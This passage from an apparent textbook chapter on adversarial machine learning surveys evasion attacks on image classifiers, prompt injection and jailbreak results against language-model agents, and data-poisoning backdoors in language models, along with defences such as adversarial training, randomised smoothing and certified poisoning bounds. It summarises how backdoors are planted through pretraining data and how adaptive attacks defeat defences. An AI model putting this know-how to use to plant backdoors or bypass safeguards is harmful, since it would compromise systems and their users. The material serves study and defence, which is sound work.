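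For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each feature to within the budget of its original value. If a pixel has brightness 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, four upward steps raise it to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient there has changed sign, the next step lowers the brightness. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

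Attackers start projected gradient descent (PGD) from random points because the loss has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak.

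A longer search for adversarial inputs finds more of a model's errors. One network trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same limit on how much the attack could change each photograph. Each accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the network's robustness.

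### Attacking without the parameters

An attacker who cannot read θ can estimate the gradient if the model returns its scores. The attacker slightly changes one feature at a time, submits each changed input and sees how the score moves. Each estimate takes one query for the original input and one for each feature. The cat classifier needs only one estimate, or 1,001 queries, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 150,000 queries for every step of PGD. Practical attacks change many features at once in random directions, which takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

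If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an input leave the label the same, and the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker then has to work close to the boundary between two labels, which takes even more queries. Queries take time and sometimes cost money, and a long run of near-identical inputs may attract attention. The survey by Grosse and colleagues also showed that many organisations limit queries or allow none.

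The attacker can instead use transfer. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the attacker can build an adversarial example against a substitute model, whose parameters they do know, and submit it to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that this works even between different kinds of model. Neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every kind it studied except decision trees.

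Most of the attacker's effort goes into getting a good substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers had the target label a small set of inputs, trained a substitute on the answers, used the substitute's gradients to generate new inputs, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, their adversarial examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. The set of inputs doubles in each round, so ten rounds starting from 100 inputs would take 102,400 queries. Labelling only a sample of the new inputs in later rounds cut this to 3,600, but made the substitute somewhat less accurate.

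These were fairly easy targets. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google intended that service for models trained on the customer's own data, whereas it had trained its ready-made image classifier on a large private collection. The same paper describes an attack on Clarifai, a commercial service, that used several public models as substitutes and sent Clarifai no preliminary queries. Only 18% of the attack's targeted examples transferred.

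Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much the choice of substitute matters. Their defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Attacking through a separately trained copy with the same defence cut it to 64.2%, and through an undefended copy only to 86.0%. An attacker who transfers examples needs fewer queries but has to guess how the target was built, and may be able to check the guess only by trying the attack.

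### The stop-sign experiments

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can set the numbers the model receives. In 2017 it was unclear whether a perturbation would survive printing, changing light and a moving camera. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues tested this by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They chose the stickers by minimising the loss for the label "Speed Limit 45", averaged over many photographs and simulated views of the sign, so that the same stickers would work from different distances and angles. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory test image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

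The experiment had important limits. The attackers had white-box access to a classifier they had trained themselves, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a whole scene. Jiajun Lu and colleagues soon reported that two standard object detectors still recognised the stickered signs, and in 2018 Eykholt's group responded with new signs that one such detector often missed. These experiments showed that adversarial examples can work in the physical world, but that success against one model in a pipeline may not carry over to the next. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over remained unanswered by these experiments.

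### Adversarial training

The most successful defence for image classifiers is to train them on attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images altered by the gradient-sign step, which cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training had almost no effect, for the same reason that random shifts barely changed the cat's score.

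Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem:

θ = the value of θ′ that minimises the average, over (x, y), of [the maximum of ℓ(f(x′; θ′), y) over x′ in S(x)]

The part in square brackets is the untargeted attack. The rest is ordinary training, except that the penalty for each example is the largest an attacker could cause. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each one against the current model, and updates the parameters using the altered examples. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

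The quality of the attack used in adversarial training matters a great deal. At larger perturbation budgets, networks trained only on gradient-sign examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be big enough. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

If the worst loss for an input is small enough, no permitted change to that input can fool the model. Computing the maximum loss would therefore provide a guarantee, but PGD only searches for it. In practice, adversarial training provides evidence that particular attacks have failed, and this evidence doesn't cover changes outside S(x). Mądry's digit classifier was trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after perturbations exceeded that size. Some budgets are too large for any model to withstand. If an attacker can change every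 pixel by more than 0.5, they can turn any image into the same flat grey.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's answer. For a linear model, computing one takes a single division. The cat classifier's weights have an L2 length of about 3.16, so a picture that scores 0.6 is 0.6 ÷ 3.16 ≈ 0.19 from the boundary, and no change with an L2 size below 0.19 can alter the answer. Exact methods also exist for neural networks, but as of 2019 none worked on large ones.

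Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by certifying a different model. They start with any classifier f and add random Gaussian noise to the input, with standard deviation σ for each feature. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever answer f gives most often across the noisy copies. Suppose that f gives the most common answer with probability at least p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 size below

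R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is about 0.64.

The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and for a small move the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those that give the right answer on 90% of the old cloud, would do worst on the new one. With two classes, the worst is a linear classifier that makes all its mistakes on the side the cloud moves towards. For a perturbation of size 0.5, even this classifier gives the original answer on about 61% of the new cloud, so the majority vote doesn't change. At 0.64 the share falls to half and the guarantee ends. The calculation doesn't use f's structure, so the method applies to networks of any size.

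Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is based on sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies of each input and a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If the sample does not establish a clear majority, the method abstains.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The model with the best result at 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the model with the best result at 3 classified 44% correctly.

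These radii are small compared with the budgets in most tests of adversarial training. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a change with an L2 size of about 6.1. For the same image, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers an equal change to every number only if that change is less than about a third of one brightness level. A certified 49% and a higher figure from an L∞ test therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes.

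### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes both white-box and black-box methods. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its models with ordinary ones in July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. The most robust models were:

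| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The first row uses the same budget as Mądry's 45.8% result from 2017, so progress has been considerable. But an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of images. The newest model in the benchmark dates from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may just have moved on to language models.

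All four leading models use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* also presents an attack designed specifically against this method. On a smaller network, the attack reduced the apparent gain in robustness but did not eliminate it. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit such tailored attacks because a defence can work better against AutoAttack than against other attacks.

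The last column shows the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. Weighting the two accuracies by how often an attacker is present, as Goodfellow does, gives a rough idea of when that loss is worthwhile. If an ordinary ImageNet model gets nothing right under attack, the defended one has higher expected accuracy only when more than about 16% of inputs come from attackers. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the threshold is about 7%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which would be wrong for a system where a single successful attack is very harmful. Bunzel also notes that the best ordinary models often have different architectures from the defended ones. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss of accuracy was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget.

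### When the input is text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount such as 0.01. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually leads to numbers that match no token. The attacker has to use a nearby token instead, which may have quite a different effect. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives this as one reason why the framework from computer vision does not carry over directly. The other is that the model produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so there is no single label for the attacker to change.

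The allowed set S(x) therefore needs a different definition. It could limit where the attacker can write and how much. A well-known gradient attack adds a suffix of only 20 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 still allows about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes. The definition could instead require that the altered text keep its meaning, which somebody then has to judge. In many real settings neither limit applies. In a jailbreak, a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions can type anything. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. The attacker usually controls only part of the input but can put almost anything in that part.

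Researchers often limit the number of attempts instead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. Prompt injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success in over 99% of cases. Some cases evidently resist repeated attack much better than others. Reports of success rates should therefore include the number of attempts, as they should include ε for attacks on images.

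The attacker still searches for the input that best produces a chosen result, but when the model's output is a paragraph of text, someone has to judge whether it counts as success. Researchers often use another model as the judge, and an adversarial input can fool that model too.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most early defences for language models were tested only against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve of them against attackers who adapted their methods to each defence. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

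The defences relied on four ideas. Some added instructions telling the model which text to trust. Two of these had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Others trained the model on examples of attacks; against one of these, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. A third group used a separate model to detect malicious text. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The remaining defences depended on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One of these failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who did not know how it worked and in 95% against one who did. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should expect the attacker to know.

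Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposed changes to earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Gradients, which are very effective on images, were the least reliable. On a subset of the tests that allowed a comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

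The attackers had large amounts of computing power and, when attacking detectors, saw the confidence score after each attempt. A real attacker might have neither advantage. The tests also used each defence's original benchmark, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. But the results still refute the original claims that the defences resisted attackers, not just a list of old attacks.

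Models improved over the following year, and by autumn 2026, attacks that people had devised in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) examined whether the problem was solved in a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which a model used software tools for a user while an attacker tried to make it call an unrelated tool. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts between them.

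The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios when the limit was 150 attempts and in 66% with the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 34% and 10% of scenarios, respectively. Three open-weight models withstood it in between 1% and 5% of scenarios at 150 attempts and in 1% at 320.

When Kurakin and colleagues built the attacking agents from three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every scenario within 150 attempts. The attacks succeeded only when the agents ran on Argon itself, and then in 13% of scenarios. A language model's robustness score can therefore become outdated as better attackers become available, even if the model hasn't changed.

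These figures probably overstate the danger to users. The unrelated tool calls were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one. The main tests also ran without the protections that Google places around its models. In a separate test with those protections on and a different attacker, 6 of 80 attacks on an older Gemini model succeeded within 25 attempts.

Protections outside the model have done better so far, though the evidence is thin. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against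 fixed rules. It cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. They used only one small model and one hand-written attack, and say that a stronger, optimised attack might still succeed. Both defences also had a precise rule to enforce. Ordinary code can check whether a response contains a known password or whether a tool call is on a permitted list, but it has no comparable way to check whether a summary is misleading.

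## Teaching a model a chosen pattern through its training data

An evasion attack exploits a mistake the model already makes. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can instead create a new mistake of their choice. But they still cannot set the parameters directly, so they have to predict what the defender's learning algorithm will do with the poisoned examples.

### A two-level problem

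Let P be a set of poisoned examples that the attack budget allows. The learner cannot tell them from the clean examples in D, so it minimises its loss on both together:

θ(P) = the value of θ′ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x; θ′), y) over all (x, y) in D and P

The attacker chooses P for its effect on the result:

P* = the permitted P that maximises A(θ(P))

Here A is the attacker's score for the trained model. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker cannot score any P without first solving the learner's problem. By poisoning the data, the attacker can only reach parameters that the learning algorithm would produce from some permitted data.

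For a very simple learner, the inner problem has a formula. Suppose a mail system estimates the normal length of a message by averaging 100 messages, which is the same as minimising squared error. Ninety-nine of them average 100 words. An attacker who wants to double the estimate by writing the hundredth must solve (9,900 + z)/100 = 200, which gives a message of z = 10,100 words. If the system used the median, that message would barely change the estimate, and the attacker would need to control about half the data to move it as far as they liked. Statisticians call the share of data needed to do this the breakdown point, and Barreno and colleagues suggested using it to compare learning algorithms.

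Neural networks have no such formula. An exact test of one choice of P requires retraining the network, which is far too expensive for a large language model. Some attackers instead adjust P using gradients computed through a few training steps on a smaller substitute model. Many just write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on training to make the model imitate them.

### General damage, a single error or a backdoor

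An attacker who wants general damage uses the model's average loss on clean test data as the score A. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoned fraction β. Their learner minimises a mixture of two average losses, (1 − β)L_clean + βL_poison. Suppose both losses are smooth, and θ₀ is the best setting for the clean data alone. A little poison then moves the parameters to approximately

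θ₀ − βH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the poison loss minus that of the clean loss at θ₀, and H is the curvature of the clean loss. The shift is proportional to β, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage is proportional to β². A tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the harm.

Halder and colleagues' language models did not follow this rule. Their perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose roughly as a power of β, with a non-integer exponent that varied with model size and training time. The proposed explanation relies on rare examples that carry much of the signal, and the idea that it extends to language models is still a hypothesis.

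In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one input xₜ to receive the label t, so A = −ℓ(f(xₜ; θ), t). The attacker doesn't alter xₜ, which may be someone else's message. In the smooth case, the loss on a single input usually has a nonzero gradient at θ₀, so it changes in proportion to β. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, then ignoring constants, the loss on the target can change by about a thousandth while the average loss changes by about a millionth. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a targeted attack.

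A backdoor attacker wants a chosen behaviour when the trigger is present and normal behaviour otherwise. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, the score is

A = −(average of ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t) + average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

The first average is small when the trigger works, and the second is small when the model handles ordinary inputs correctly, which lets it pass ordinary tests. For the attack to take effect, someone still has to present the trigger to the trained model.

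### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning can teach a model something false even though every example is correctly labelled. *Poison Frogs!*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), showed how this can happen with photographs.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a fish, xₜ, as a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image p that minimises

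‖φ(p) − φ(xₜ)‖² + λ‖p − b‖²

where φ gives the network's internal features for an image. The first term makes p resemble the fish inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog to a person. The defender sees a dog and labels it "dog". Training then teaches the network that features like these mean "dog", and the unaltered photograph of the fish has features like these.

A single poisoned image was enough when the defender retrained only the network's last layer. When the defender trained the whole network, φ changed too, and the attack needed about 50 images, each with a faint overlay of the target. The attacker also had to know φ, so this version requires white-box access or a good substitute for φ.

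### The Kearns–Li bound

By the Kearns–Li bound, poisoning a fraction β ≥ ε/(1 + ε) of the training data is in general enough to keep a learner from reaching an overall error rate of ε. For ε = 5%, the threshold is about 4.8%.

Counting examples shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to a rare type, and two rules give this type opposite labels but agree on everything else. Among 1,000 clean examples, 50 are of the rare type and have the right label. The attacker adds 50 more with the wrong label. The learner now has equal evidence for both rules, and if it picks the wrong one, it will err on 5% of future inputs. The attacker supplied 50 of the 1,050 examples, or 4.8%. Barreno and colleagues report that Kearns and Li showed the bound is tight for some classes of learners.

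Targeted attacks can succeed with far less poison because they barely change the overall error. If the rare type made up one input in 100,000, the attacker could match the number of clean examples with about one poisoned example in 100,000. A backdoor's trigger may not occur in the clean data at all. The attacker then has no clean examples to outnumber and needs only enough poison for the model to learn the pattern.

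### Ten messages against a spam filter

The attacks on SpamBayes show the difference between broad and narrow poisoning in a real filter. SpamBayes combines word scores, like the simpler filter described earlier, but can also label a message as unsure. Barreno and colleagues assumed that every attack message would enter the training data labeled as spam. That label is correct, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

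The indiscriminate attack, called a dictionary attack, fills spam with ordinary words. Its optimal version contains every possible token, including symbols and misspellings. Nobody could send that in practice, so the experiments also used a standard English dictionary and a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings.

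In the targeted version, the focused attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in the expected message and puts them in the attack messages. Training on these messages makes the filter treat the guessed words as much more suspicious, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly. Guessing half the words is therefore usually enough to keep the filter from classifying the message as legitimate.

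The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their accuracy on a set of quiz messages. If the message lowers accuracy much more than ordinary messages do, the defence rejects it. The table gives results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, in which about ten were attacks:

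| Attack | Legitimate mail correctly classified, no defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% of targets | 19% of targets |
| Focused, all the words guessed | 0% of targets | 21% of targets |

The defence caught every dictionary attack message, but it caught only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Barreno and colleagues think this is because a dictionary attack harms almost all legitimate mail, including the quiz messages, while a focused attack harms one future message, and the quiz probably contains nothing like it. Better guesses make detection slightly more likely because the attack then shares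 more words with other mail.

The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower. It might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter most needs to learn from.

### 250 documents in a language model

Ten messages were 1% of that training set. For a large language model, even 0.1% of the data can mean hundreds of millions of tokens, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of poisoning depends on the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned samples in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

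The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much data. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination three times.

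Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

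The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text. To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, the team also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

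Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the switch more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more. The number of examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the settings the team tried.

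A plausible explanation is that the trigger is rare, so more clean text adds nothing that contradicts the link between the trigger and the behaviour, and does little to weaken it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The gibberish backdoor also didn't have to survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When the team trained its poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, the success rate of the German backdoor fell almost to zero. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor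 may not train against it.

### Harder behaviours and later training

The closest follow-up in 2026 planted a different behaviour, so it neither replicates nor refutes the 250-document result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent that operates a computer through typed commands download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the text used in a model's first and longest stage of training, and then put each model through three stages of post-training on clean data.

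Researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus with roughly 500,000 short documents. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The agent showed no sign of the backdoor on clean inputs and was about as capable as one trained without poison.

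Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change, produced the 92.7%, while those that imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves intact what the model has learned as a fact.

With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size, though each of these runs used a single seed. The behaviour was more complex than in Souly's earlier study and had to survive post-training. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens compared with an average of 1,680. The run closest to Souly's 250 documents in total tokens used 2,500 documents, and its 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends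 on their content and the behaviour they are meant to teach.

It is also unclear whether larger models retain poison better. In Hu's main experiment, success rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a milder aim, making a model favour one company over its rival. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison, a 65-million-parameter model favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and 7.4 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, clean fine-tuning reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. The two studies differed in the behaviour they targeted, the poison they used and the post-training they applied, so we cannot tell which of these explains the opposite results.

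### Getting poison into the data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training set. An outside attacker has to get it there through channels the developer collects data from, as the Gmail spammers did with the "not spam" button.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early and disputed example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, and ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the incident as poisoning. But some of the offensive posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told Tay to repeat. Those posts required no learning, so the attack behind them worked through evaluation inputs. Microsoft didn't explain the flaw in its apology, so it is unclear how much the conversations changed the model.

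*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and others, was the first thorough study of the problem at web scale. One of the two attacks it describes, the split-view attack, works on datasets published as lists of web addresses. A curator checks the pages once, but users of the dataset download them later, when some of the domain names have expired. An attacker who buys those names can replace the content. The paper estimates that in 2022, $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

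The frontrunning attack works on sites such as Wikipedia that anyone can edit and that publish periodic snapshots. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article makes a malicious edit just before. The edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers reverse it within minutes. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the research on this attack that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training corpus.

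Both attacks have inexpensive defences. A curator can publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each item, so that anyone who downloads the item later can detect a change. A site can randomise the timing of its snapshots or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

Hashes do not help if the poison is already on the page when the curator first collects it. An attacker could put it there through a public comment section. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that such a comment reaches a training set by multiplying three probabilities. About 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had comments. When the team replaced real comments with its own text, 71.9% of that text survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned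 pages in the training set would have to target roughly 190,000 pages.

Automated commenting could plausibly reach that number, but Graf and colleagues only simulated it. Some real websites would have blocked the bots, and they tested only one set of filters. Their comments were also much shorter than the documents in Souly's experiment, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 of them might not be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about companies and products.

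Planting text in a database that a model searches while answering is a different attack from poisoning its training data, because it changes the model's input but not its parameters.

### Filters and their limits

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenders can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can remove suspicious examples. In one well-known method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the defender first trains a network on the suspect data and examines its internal features for each class. Poisoned examples often share a strong feature that clean ones lack, so they stand out along the direction in which the class's features vary most. The defender removes them and trains again.

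Filtering is harder when only a few documents out of billions are poisoned, because the attack may succeed even if the filter misses only a small number. Hu's most effective documents also looked like ordinary technical writing. Graf and colleagues suggest relying more on where text comes from. A developer could remove comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare successive copies of a page and treat new comments with suspicion.

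Suspect data can also look safe when a model is trained on it alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 clean lists, written by the original model for other users or for no named user. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

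Clean data could strengthen the poison, and a simple equation may help explain why. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is a + b, where a comes from the task of continuing lists and b from the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so the data show only that a + b is high. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then tends to attribute German to the task, so the poison has no effect when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, so a must be near zero and b high.

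Besides hidden signals in numbers, the same study found the effect with archaic bird names, which made a model write like someone from the nineteenth century, and with mislabelled images of digits. The effect required a minimum amount of poison and clean data that closely resembled the poison. But an auditor who tests each dataset separately could approve two that produce a backdoor together.

After training, a developer can search for triggers or train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this further training slowly weakened their German backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), reported that backdoors deliberately trained into language models could survive standard safety training, especially in larger models.

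### Certified defences

Some defences come with a proof. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), limits the general damage to a learner that first removes outliers and then minimises its loss. If there are α poisoned examples for every clean one, then for any parameters θ,

average clean loss after the attack ≤ average clean loss at θ + α × (largest loss at θ of any example the filter would accept)

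The bound holds because the learner picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data. That total is therefore no higher than the total at θ, and the clean part cannot exceed it because losses are never negative. The defender can then search for the θ that minimizes the right-hand side.

The protection this gives depends on the data. On two image datasets, the bound showed that an attacker could do little damage even against a simple filter. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could still raise the error rate from 12% to 23%. The guarantee covers average loss on the training data, and extending it to new inputs requires further assumptions. Like the quiz in the SpamBayes defence, it gives little protection against an attack on a single chosen target.

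*Deep Partition Aggregation*, by Levine and Feizi (2021), protects individual predictions. The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. An inserted example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 150 of 250 models vote "cat" and 80 vote "dog", the attacker must switch at least 35 votes to produce a tie, so inserting fewer than 35 examples cannot change the answer. This guarantee holds for any poison, including clean-label examples and backdoors.

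Using more models strengthens the guarantee but leaves each model less data to learn from. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on the harder CIFAR-10 dataset. Even if all the models agreed, a language-model developer would need more than 500 separately trained models to certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, and each would learn from less than 0.2% of the data.

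## Attacks that use both stages, and how the two goals compare

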